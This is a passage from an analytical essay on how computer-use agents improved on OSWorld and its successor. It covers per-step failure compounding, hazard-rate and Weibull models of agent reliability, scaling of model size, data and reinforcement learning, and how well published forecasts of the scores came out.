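When a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, its score improves mostly on the short tasks and barely on the long ones. If the rate then rises to 99.75%, the score on the long tasks jumps from 4% to 45%, while progress on the short ones seems to slow. The failure rate per step falls by about three-quarters in both cases.

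The log-odds scale doesn't remove this distortion, because it corrects for the lack of room near 100% but not for the multiplication of many small risks. To correct for that, we can take logarithms of the formula, which gives −ln P = −n ln p. When failures are rare, −ln p is almost the same as the failure rate per step, so two scores on the same tasks show by what factor that rate has changed, even if n is unknown.

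We can check whether all-or-nothing marking created the fast gains of summer 2025 by estimating the failure rate per step. If each task took 30 steps, the official scores with 100 steps allowed imply that this rate fell from 3.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.9% for Sonnet 4, 1.5% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.6% for Opus 5. The rate fell by about 5% a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, 14% a month between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 7% a month between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 11% a month between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5.

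Improvement was still faster in the second interval, which ends with Sonnet 4.5, so compounding alone didn't cause the speed-up. But with only 50 steps allowed, the difference was small: the implied failure rate fell by about 7% a month before Sonnet 4 and 9% a month after it. This matches the earlier finding that much of Sonnet 4.5's advantage came late in long attempts.

### Does the formula predict the long tasks?

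If p^n were exactly right, a model's score on short tasks would determine its score on long ones. Opus 4.7 passed 78% of the short tasks, which implies a success rate of 99.2% per step. Over 318 steps, that gives a 7% chance of finishing a task. It finished 13.9%, or 15 tasks instead of about eight. If its true success rate were 7%, it would finish at least that many only about one time in a hundred.

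The following results come from the same calculation for other models, assuming that long tasks take 10.6 times as many steps as short ones. GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once on the long tasks, while the others sent one at a time.

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 15% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 8% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 7% | 13.9% |
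| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 3% | 8.3% |

The formula works fairly well given how crude it is. It correctly predicts that models passing about three-quarters of the short tasks will finish few of the long ones. But it underestimates five of the six models, and it ranks Sonnet 4.6 last, even though Sonnet did nearly twice as well as the two models ranked just above it.

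Small changes to the inputs change the predictions a lot. With Opus 4.7's corrected short-task score of 82.8%, the formula predicts 13.5% on the long tasks, almost exactly the actual result. The definition of a step matters even more. When Opus 4.7 could send several actions at once, it averaged 597 actions over 161 exchanges with the computer. Starting from a short-task score of 78%, the formula predicts 0.7% if each action counts as a step and 26% if each exchange does. The model actually scored 18.2% in this setup.

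Neither count is the number of steps the task requires. The median OSWorld task needs only six steps, so agents spend most of their 30 looking around, checking and correcting mistakes, or repeating themselves. An agent that checks its work more often takes more steps, and the formula counts each one as another chance to fail.

Recovery also changes the meaning of p, which becomes the share of steps that leave no lasting damage. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps. If it never repairs one, it finishes 21% of 30-step tasks. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 1% of steps leave lasting damage and it finishes 74%. If it repairs 90%, it finishes 86%, four times its original score, while making mistakes just as often. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives some evidence of such progress on software tasks. Researchers read a sample of failed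 attempts and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the failed action.

The formula's biggest fault is treating all tasks as equally hard. If an agent had a success rate of 99.9% per step on half of a benchmark's tasks and 98% on the other half, it would pass 76% of them when each takes 30 steps. From that average, the formula predicts 5% at 318 steps, but the agent would pass 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

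Real tasks do differ this much. Agent S3 with GPT-5 passed about 128 of the 361 OSWorld tasks on all ten attempts. If every task had offered the same 62.6% chance of success, it would have done so on only about three. The partial scores on the long tasks provide similar evidence. Opus 4.8 met 54.8% of the checkpoints. If it had met each of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have finished fewer than one task in ten million. It finished 20.6% of them, so the checkpoints it met must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

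### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the same model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using METR's results on software tasks. He measured a task's length by the time it takes a person and assumed that each additional minute carries the same risk of failure, called the hazard rate. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones.

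A score can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly because a task is a series of steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. Toby Ord modelled this with a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If his model is right, agents are probably poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord called the evidence only suggestive and didn't claim that the hazard rate was exactly constant.

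METR's data already suggested that the hazard was not constant. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 3.1 times shorter than those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a ratio of four to six, so agents did worse on short tasks than the model predicts from their results on longer ones.

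In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's results with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the success rate at length t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall timescale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, it declines, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model, with values around 0.6 for most, and found a k of 0.37 for people. Progress between models came mostly from changes in λ, which lowered the hazard at every task length, while k barely changed. That fits a smooth improvement in general reliability better than the arrival of a new ability to survive long tasks.

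OSWorld and its successor offer a rough check on other kinds of work. The median task in the successor takes a person 48 times as long as the median OSWorld task. Given either of Opus 4.7's OSWorld scores, a constant hazard predicts that it would finish less than 0.1% of the successor's tasks. With k at 0.6, the prediction is 8% or 15%, depending on which score is used. Opus 4.7 actually finished 13.9%. The check is rough because it treats every task as having the median length, and accounting for the successor's shorter tasks would raise the predictions. Still, the result favours Ord's revised view over his original one.

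An agent's hazard, which is its chance of failing at each moment if it hasn't failed yet, can seem to fall with task length even if the agent doesn't become more reliable during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve could look the same if every task had a constant hazard but some tasks had a higher one than others. Agents rarely finish long tasks with a high hazard, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from tasks with a low one.

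Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant hazard, an agent should be just as likely to pass a task twice in two separate attempts as to pass a task of the same difficulty and twice the length once. If the hazard declines during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second half of a long task than in a fresh attempt at one half as long, so two separate successes should be less likely than one success at double the length.

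In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model. For the five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. The hazard may actually rise during a task, or human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that separate attempts at a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed.

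Experiments that lengthen the same task avoid much of this difficulty. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues built a synthetic task of this kind and compared standard models with ones that reason before answering. The title refers to an effect that follows from the p^n formula. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps, but the length of task the model can finish half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138.

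*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzes 10,664 recorded attempts at tasks of different lengths. Geometric decay, in which success falls as p^n, fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. The kind of task affected the decay nearly as much as the model did. So p^n describes a single kind of task reasonably well, and it fits poorly mainly when a benchmark mixes many kinds, as OSWorld does.

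### Telling one kind of jump from another

A sudden rise in an agent's score can have three different causes. All-or-nothing marking can make the score jump while the skill improves steadily. The agent can gain the last skill it was missing, as happened when a second model took over clicking for o3. Or the model can learn something abruptly during training, as in the runs that learned to add 40-digit numbers.

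Researchers can test whether the scoring method causes the jump by rescoring the same attempts with partial credit. If the scoring method is the only cause, the partial-credit score should rise smoothly. The jump should also come later for longer tasks, because they require a higher success rate per step.

The scores on the long tasks allow a rough version of this test. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, full completion rose by 2.4 points and the partial score by 5.9. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, they rose by 10.8 and 13.5 points. Both measures rose much more the second time, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the whole difference, but the benchmark's tasks may have changed before Opus 5's test.

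If the jump came instead from gaining a missing skill, a separate test of that skill, such as pointing at small targets, should improve sharply while tests of other skills don't, and one type of failure should become much rarer. The strongest evidence comes from giving the older model a replacement for the missing skill. If its score jumps to about the newer model's level, researchers have found the cause. The MMLU experiment also involved a missing skill. The smaller Qwen models that scored zero may still have known history and law, but they couldn't show it without the answer format.

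A score can jump when agents gain a missing skill, even if every skill improves smoothly. If clicking works only 5% of the time, even perfect planning can't lift the score above 5%, so years of better planning barely raise the score until clicking improves. That improvement may have taken years of gradual work or one training run.

Researchers can settle that last question only by testing the model at many points during training, with a continuous measure such as the probability of the correct action. A real transition would appear as a bend or jump in that measure at a particular stage, and repeating the run with different seeds would show whether it happens reliably or by chance.

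Claude Sonnet 4.5's jump nearly disappears when attempts are limited to 50 steps. The public evidence tentatively suggests that the jump came from a much better ability to rescue attempts that are going badly. Researchers could test this by stopping Sonnet 4 after 50 steps, letting Sonnet 4.5 take over the unfinished attempts, and then doing the reverse. If Sonnet 4.5 rescued many of the attempts it took over and Sonnet 4 rescued few, late recovery would account for much of the jump. Researchers would need Anthropic's training records to find out whether that skill arrived abruptly.

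## Does scaling explain the gains in interface skills?

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, passed 5.0% of the tasks in the official OSWorld-Verified results. OpenCUA-72B, which its developers built from that model according to *OpenCUA*, passed 45.0%. In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured a higher score for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 10.6%, in their own test. Even with that score, the two models are at least 34 points apart and the same size, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the gap. Scaling could still explain it if scaling includes more training data or more practice.

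### Ten times the parameters

The OpenCUA team also trained smaller versions of Qwen2.5-VL. With up to 100 steps per task, the agent with 7 billion parameters passed 26.6% of the tasks, the one with 32 billion 34.8%, and the one with 72 billion 45.0%.

The models differed in training as well as size. The smallest trained on 200 billion tokens, the middle one on about 95 billion and the largest on about 266 billion. The largest also trained on 8,000 attempts by OpenAI's o3 working with the clicking model Jedi. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the middle model's extra training took about twice as much computation as the smallest one's, and the largest model's took about six times as much as the middle one's.

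In log-odds, the two gains are almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.43. Progress seems to speed up when plotted against model size, because the first gain took a more than fourfold increase in parameters and the second took little more than a doubling. It seems to slow down when plotted against training computation instead. We can't tell which curve is right from three models that differ in several ways.

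Other teams have also trained agents of more than one size. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes the largest pair: an agent with 397 billion parameters and one with more than a trillion, both trained with the same recipe.

| Agent | Parameters | Scores | Log-odds gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 7 billion, 72 billion | 26.6%, 45.0% | 0.80 |
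| EvoCUA | 8 billion, 32 billion | 46.1%, 56.7% | 0.71 |
| DeepMiner-Mano | 7 billion, 72 billion | 40.1%, 53.9% | 0.55 |
| ScaleCUA | 3 billion, 32 billion | 12.4%, 17.7% | 0.41 |
| Qwen-CUA | 397 billion, over 1 trillion | 86.2%, 87.6% | At most 0.31 |

The first three rows use official results from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, and the last two use the developers' own figures. XLANG Lab helped build both the test and the agent in the last row.

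The larger model scored higher in every comparison, but not by much. At these rates, ten times the parameters would raise an agent's score from 50% to between 58% and 69%. Claude's scores rose by 2.4 in log-odds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, in less than a year and a half. Even at the highest rate in the table, a gain that large would have required about a thousand times the parameters if size were the only cause. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but that much growth is not plausible.

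The rates are rough because few teams changed only model size. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised the ratio of general data from 25% for their smallest model to 75% for their largest. They also found that general data lowers scores on interface tests, so their figure probably understates the effect of size.

Model size improves single-step accuracy more than one would expect from the OSWorld scores. *OpenCUA* includes AgentNetBench, a test in which a model chooses the next action at each step of 100 recorded tasks. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL models chose correctly 48.0% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 64.8% with 32 billion and 67.0% with 72 billion. On OSWorld, the two larger models both scored poorly, at 3.9% and 5.0%.

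OpenCUA-32B chose the correct action 79.1% of the time on a test that closely resembles its training data. The median OSWorld task needs at least six actions. An agent that gets each action right 67% of the time would get six in a row right 9% of the time, compared with 24% for an agent at 79%. The actual OSWorld scores were 5.0% for the untrained 72-billion-parameter model and 34.8% for OpenCUA-32B. A moderate difference in single-step accuracy can therefore account for a large part of the gap between trained and untrained models.

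### More recordings, or better ones

To test the effect of more data, the OpenCUA team trained an older, smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on varying numbers of recorded human tasks. Its average score on three tests rose by 72% when the number of Ubuntu recordings increased from 3,000 to 10,000, and by 125% when the number of Windows and macOS recordings increased from 3,000 to 14,000. In both cases the score grew roughly with the square root of the data, so four times as many recordings gave about twice the score. That can't continue for long, since no score can exceed 100%, and three data points over less than a fivefold range don't show where the gains would start to slow.

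Recordings from other operating systems helped too. With 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, the model passed 9.8% of the OSWorld tasks, all of which run on Ubuntu. Adding 3,000 more from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS raised this to 18.5%.

How the team used the recordings mattered more than how many it had. Training directly on about 27,000 recordings of screens and actions gave a success rate of 4.4%, while the full recipe reached 18.5% with the same amount of recorded work. The recipe's main addition was written reasoning for each step, in which the model reviews what the last action changed, notes mistakes and plans the next move. With plain recordings, success rose little as their number grew, and much less than with the full recipe. A test of plain recordings alone would therefore have suggested that more demonstrations hardly help.

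Liu and colleagues varied how much of their own training data they used and report that scores on most tests rose logarithmically, with gains mostly flattening out beyond 75% of the data. This flattening is not strong evidence of a limit, because a logarithmic curve would look flat there even if it never stopped rising. Each doubling of the data adds the same amount, and going from 75% to 100% is less than half a doubling. On one set of browser tasks, scores kept rising almost in a straight line up to the full dataset.

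The kind of data matters a great deal, as a comparison of the two projects shows. Both trained an agent from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. ScaleCUA's data contained 17.1 million examples of finding things on a screen but only 19,000 trajectories, about 15,000 of which came from a program that moved through interfaces without a goal. OpenCUA's data contained roughly 40,000 goal-directed tasks carried out by people. ScaleCUA-32B found more of the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, 59.2% against 55.3%. But with 50 steps, it passed only 17.7% of the OSWorld tasks, while OpenCUA-32B passed 34.1% of the revised ones. Even OpenCUA's 7-billion-parameter model did better than ScaleCUA-32B. The test conditions differed somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of two, particularly since the untrained 72-billion-parameter model scored higher on Liu and colleagues' test than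 on the official one.

Some studies extend the curves much further. *Video2GUI* (2026) increased the interface data in pre-training from zero to 200 billion tokens. The model's accuracy rose from about 41% to 56.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from about 55% to 67.6% on OSWorld-G, which is built from OSWorld screens. Neither curve had levelled off, though both tests measure only pointing. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) trained models on up to five million examples of how interfaces respond to actions, collected by software exploring on its own. Each doubling of the data improved results by about the same amount, and the benefit held for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

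*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) separates the quantity of training data from its variety more carefully than other studies, but its agents call software functions instead of operating a screen. It fits a formula to results from 849 trained models. Their training data differed in the number of applications, the number of tasks per application, and the number and complexity of the datasets the tasks used. In the formula, more applications and richer data raise the ceiling on performance, while more tasks per application only change how quickly a model approaches it.

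The researchers left the runs that used the most training computation out of the fit, then used the formula to predict their results. Its average error was 0.03 on a normalised score, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only the quantity of data. They also report successful predictions for up to 16 times the computation. If interface training works the same way, another thousand LibreOffice tasks would soon add little, and a few hundred tasks in unfamiliar programs would add more.

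### Practice measured in GPU-hours

For reinforcement learning, the best-tested scaling law comes from mathematics problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the pass rate R to the computation C spent on practice:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If f is the share of the possible gain achieved so far, the formula can also be written as

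ln(f / (1 − f)) = B · ln(C / C_mid)

On the log-odds scale, then, progress towards the ceiling is a straight line against the logarithm of computation.

On an ordinary percentage scale, the same progress forms an S-shaped curve. With invented values of 40% for the start, 80% for the ceiling, 10,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, raising the computation from 3,000 to 30,000 GPU-hours would lift the pass rate by 21 points, from 49% to 70%. Raising it from 90,000 to 900,000 would add less than four points. A developer that gave its model ten times as much practice between two releases could therefore produce a gain as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 while staying on the curve.

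Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They tested the model on problems from the same collection that it hadn't been trained on. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, so few universities could repeat it.

The training recipes had different performance ceilings, and more computation would not have closed the gaps. Making the calculations in the model's last layer more precise raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Gains from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on having a larger model.

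Curves may be less regular for desktop tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one, in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount. Both fit the existing results very well, because most runs end long before they reach a ceiling. In mathematics, both gave reliable predictions for up to twice the computation. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning, which have more in common with computer use, because the results varied too much from one point to the next.

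*Qwen-CUA* plots the agent's score on interface tasks it hadn't practised. In the last round of reinforcement learning, the score rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 after 1,000. These changes are too small to show where the score would stop improving. The curve also understates how much practice contributed, because models from earlier rounds had already helped choose the data the agent learned from before this round.

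More reinforcement learning does little to improve interface skills if the training is all on other tasks. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Working alone, o3 still passed only 23.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA agent.

### Can general ability predict interface skill?

A different kind of scaling law skips the training details and works from test scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores were so closely related that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation, and the first of them, a kind of general ability, captured nearly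 80%. They then linked computation to ability, and ability to performance on a harder task:

S ≈ θ · ln C + ν

log-odds of error ≈ β · S + α

S stands for the model's abilities and C for its training computation. Each family of models has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. All families share β and α, so two models with the same general abilities should do equally well on the harder task, whoever built them.

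With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They found that programming ability mattered most. Their harder tasks came from AgentBench and AgentBoard, where agents work with text, such as commands or descriptions of a room, and don't have to find buttons on a screenshot.

The OSWorld scores conflict with the assumption that β and α are the same for every model. o3 was far better than Qwen2.5-VL-32B at mathematics and programming, but on its own it scored 12 points below the OpenCUA agent built from that Qwen model. A version of the law for interface tasks would need to include at least one more ability, and adding pointing accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. Without OpenCUA training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B found more of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets than an OpenCUA agent built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B (39.4% against 23.7%), but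 it completed fewer OSWorld tasks (3.9% against 23.1%).

General ability does seem to matter when a separate system finds where to click. With Jedi in that role, o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points. Ruan and colleagues' method might therefore predict how agents with the same interface training rank, even if it fails to predict how much that training improves their scores.

### Small models a year later

Small agents improved about as fast as large ones. If size were the main cause of the gains, they should have improved much less. With 50 steps, OpenCUA-7B passed 28.2% of the tasks in July 2025 and EvoCUA-8B passed 46.1% in January 2026. *SCALECUA* (2026), which is not the similarly named project by Liu and colleagues, reports 68.7% for a 9-billion-parameter model in July 2026. In log-odds, small agents gained about 0.14 a month between the first two results and 0.16 between the last two, compared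 with about 0.13 a month for the Claude models.

The developers measured the last of the three scores themselves. They also applied their training to two other models of similar size from different families, and all three models ended up scoring within about two points of each other. This suggests the training contributed a good deal, although all three starting models were recent.

H Company's Holo3 is a more extreme case. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it takes little compute to run. It averaged 80.4% in the official results of April 2026. Nine months earlier, OpenCUA-A3B, which has 16 billion parameters and also uses about 3 billion per token, had scored 17.7%.

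However, a newer small model may have used more computation than an older one of the same size because it trained on far more text, images and recorded screens. This could explain a large part of the improvement. The comparison rules out growth in parameter count as the explanation for small agents' progress, but not more data or computation.

Large models may also have helped the small ones indirectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning that OpenCUA's agents learned from, and o3 with Jedi supplied attempts for the 72-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude models to label their data. H Company has coding agents build the applications in which its models practise. A small model's scores can therefore reflect computation that another company spent on a large model.

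OpenCUA-72B can't have gained all its skill by copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose explanations it was trained on, because it scored 45.0% and Claude scored 35.6%. Claude only explained actions that people had already taken, which is easier than choosing them, so the people who recorded those actions contributed at least as much as Claude did. A fair test would train the same small model twice on the same tasks, once with reasoning written by a large model and once with reasoning written by a small one. If the second agent did nearly as well, the size of the model that wrote the reasoning would be a minor factor.

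### Where researchers disagree

*UI-Oceanus* predicts further gains from scaling because its results were still rising at the largest amount of data and the largest model tested. Its experiments support this only up to 32 billion parameters. At a larger scale, moving from Qwen-CUA to its trillion-parameter version added 1.4 points on short tasks, or about five more tasks completed.

Others think the models were already capable enough and that something specific held them back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the word "unhobbling" in 2024 for removing such obstacles. He counted it as a source of progress alongside computing power and better algorithms, so he wasn't arguing against scale. The best evidence for his idea is that o3 gained 28 points from a small clicking model, with no change to o3 itself. The idea fits Qwen2.5-VL-72B less well. If a single obstacle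 had held that model back, a modest number of examples should have brought out most of its ability. But OpenCUA's scores rose steadily as the number of recordings grew, which looks more like learning.

*Qwen-CUA* argues that larger models are not enough, and that developers also have to scale up environments, the variety of tasks and the means of checking results. The Qwen team trained its model on about 40,000 automatically graded tasks, using tens of thousands of virtual desktops at once. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on the short tasks, while Alibaba's general model Qwen3.7 scored 73.3%. The difference is 0.82 in log-odds, nearly seven times what the trillion-parameter version added. If Qwen3.7 is of similar size, the comparison strongly favours the team's view, which is still an argument for scaling, but of tasks and practice instead of parameters.

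*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress on long tasks now depends less on "longer budgets or larger models" than on agents that can follow a changing screen, keep track of the whole task and correct their own mistakes. The study varied the budgets but couldn't vary the size of the leading models, which is secret. Qwen-CUA did compare sizes, and more than doubling the model's size raised full completion of the long tasks from 18.5% to 21.2% and the partial score from 48.4% to 53.3%. Special training had made a larger difference, raising full completion from Qwen3.7's 2.5% to 18.5%. These results support the conclusion of *OSWorld 2.0*. But better memory and self-correction may come partly from larger models, so the two explanations aren't really alternatives.

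Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) calls larger models and more tokens "a dead end". The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it is developing a rival design, in which a larger model plans and a separate, fast model handles the mouse and keyboard. Its main evidence is WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions. People complete more than 95% of the tasks, and models do far worse. The company says that more parameters don't narrow this gap, but it gives no scores by model size.

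It also says that agents bypassed the interface on most of the long tasks, but the benchmark's designers found this in about a third of the attempts they examined. Its argument about speed is stronger, because agents already click too late on moving targets such as the hotel site's pop-up, and larger models are usually slower.

### What the companies keep secret

All the direct measurements come from open models or from companies that publish their recipes. The Claude models provide the cleanest record of progress, but outsiders don't know their number of parameters, the amount of training data, or how much of the reinforcement learning involved using computers. *OpenCUA* criticizes the same lack of disclosure about the leading commercial agents in general.

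Without these figures, very different explanations could account for the rise from 41.4% for Sonnet 4 to 62.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 could be the same size as Sonnet 4 but have had ten times as much practice on virtual desktops. It could also have had much better pre-training and the same amount of practice. Or Anthropic could have bought better tasks and used no more computation than it did on Sonnet 4.

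Publishing a model's total training computation would be of limited help, because it doesn't show how much went into general text and how much into operating software. To tell whether scaling explains the gains, outsiders would need one leading model's scores before and after each stage of training, along with the computation and number of interface tasks used in each stage.

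## Were the gains forecast, and can the next jump be?

Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly why Claude Sonnet 4.5 was so much better than Sonnet 4, but a forecaster can predict a score without knowing its cause. Several groups forecast OSWorld scores for specific dates before the fast gains of 2025, and the official results show how accurate those forecasts were.

### A scenario that expected 65%

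*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed fictional account of how AI might develop. Its chapter on mid-2025 describes assistants that order food and add up a month's expenses, and a footnote forecasts that such agents will score 65% on OSWorld. When the account was published, OpenAI's first agent had scored 38%. A later footnote forecasts 80% for Agent-1, a model that a fictional company releases in early 2026.

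The text gives no OSWorld score for December 2025, although some readers quote more exact dates, including 80% inside a laboratory by that month. The date seems to come from the story, in which the company finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it a few months later.

The table compares both forecasts with the official results in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. Here, "mid-2025" ends in August and "early 2026" ends in March.

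| Forecast | Best scaffold by then | Best single model by then | First scaffold to reach it | First single model to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% in mid-2025 | CoACT-1, 60.8% | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S3 with ten attempts, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 |
| 80% in early 2026 | HIPPO Agent, 74.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | Pointer Agent, May 2026 | Holo3, April 2026 |

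The first forecast was nearly right for scaffolds and about six months too early for single models. The second was only a few weeks early, though Holo3 is a small, specialised model and not much like Agent-1. In July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became the first general model with an official score above 80%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast also had an odd shape, with a burst of progress in the summer of 2025 followed by slower gains. In log-odds, the forecast score rose by about 0.23 a month from 38% in April 2025 to 65% at the end of August, then by only 0.11 a month to reach 80% by the end of March 2026. The slower rate was close to the Claude models' average of 0.13. Claude did improve quickly that summer, at 0.20 a month, but its rise started from a lower score and ended a month later than the forecast one.

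### Late by weeks, or by months?

The first forecast is harder to grade than the table suggests because the test changed. XLANG Lab introduced the revised tasks on 28 July 2025, almost four months after the scenario appeared. In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that the scenario's predictions were "late by weeks, not months", but Aaron Staley objected that the forecast referred to the original tasks.

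The argument that followed was about whether the new tasks were easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old tasks and about 36% on the new ones, while OpenAI's agent fell from 38% to 31%. Both results are correct, but they lead to very different grades for the forecast. If Claude's change in log-odds is the right conversion, 65% on the old tasks corresponds to about 73% on the new ones. Agent S3 came within a fraction of a point of that in December 2025, and single models reached it in April 2026. If the change for OpenAI's agent is the right one, 65% corresponds to about 58%, which CoACT-1 had already passed at the beginning of August 2025.

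Claude's result is probably the better guide, since OpenAI measured its 38% itself and used more steps. But two models are too few to settle the question.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and the forecaster Eli Lifland belongs to, graded its own scenario more severely than *Checking in on AI-2027* did. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. Progress was especially slow on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%.

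A simple version of the same measure for OSWorld divides the time the scenario allowed by the time agents took. For the 65% forecast, single models progressed at a little under half the expected pace and scaffolds at about 80% of it. For the 80% forecast, the pace based on Holo3's result was roughly 95% of that expected. A single multiplier for "progress in computer use" would hide most of these differences.

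### What 352 forecasters thought

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several AI benchmarks a year ahead. Most participants came through its newsletter or posts on X. They tended to be early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 352 of them answered the question about OSWorld. The best score at the time was 24.5%, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%.

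The actual result was 72.6%, from Agent S3 with ten attempts at each task. In log-odds, the forecasters expected about three-quarters of the actual improvement. If the question had been about single models, they would have been almost exactly right, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the official results at the end of the year with 62.9%.

Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 127 valid ranges, 85.8% contained it. Epoch AI calculated that share from an initial result of 66.3%, so it may be slightly different for the corrected result. Most of these participants had therefore considered a rise of this size possible, but ranges for a single event can't show whether the group is well calibrated in general.

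In their written reasons, forecasters who predicted high scores thought OSWorld was an engineering problem that would yield to effort, while those who predicted low scores thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI thinks the second group overstated the need for those skills, because typed commands can replace so much of the clicking. But that group had identified a real obstacle, since OpenAI's o3 more than doubled its score once a second model did its clicking. They were wrong to assume that the obstacle would last.

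A much smaller group on the forecasting platform Metaculus did better on the same question. *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (Metaculus, 2024) records a median forecast of 70.8% from ten participants in early 2025, 72.3% by June, and 71.9% in the latest estimate, from 12 people. The latest estimate was less than a percentage point from the result, but that was partly luck, because nobody could have known in February that the top result would come from making ten attempts per task. The best official result of 2025 for a scaffold that made one attempt per task was 67.1%, from UiPath's Screen Agent.

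Manifold's market on the same question paid out on 70% to 80%. If the 66.3% figure had stood, people who bet on 60% to 70% would have won.

We can't tell from forecasts of a year-end score whether anybody foresaw a jump. Someone who expected steady gains all year and someone who expected no gains until September could both have forecast 65%.

Another question in the survey was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before this jump and about 10% too high after it.

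### Drawing a line through earlier scores

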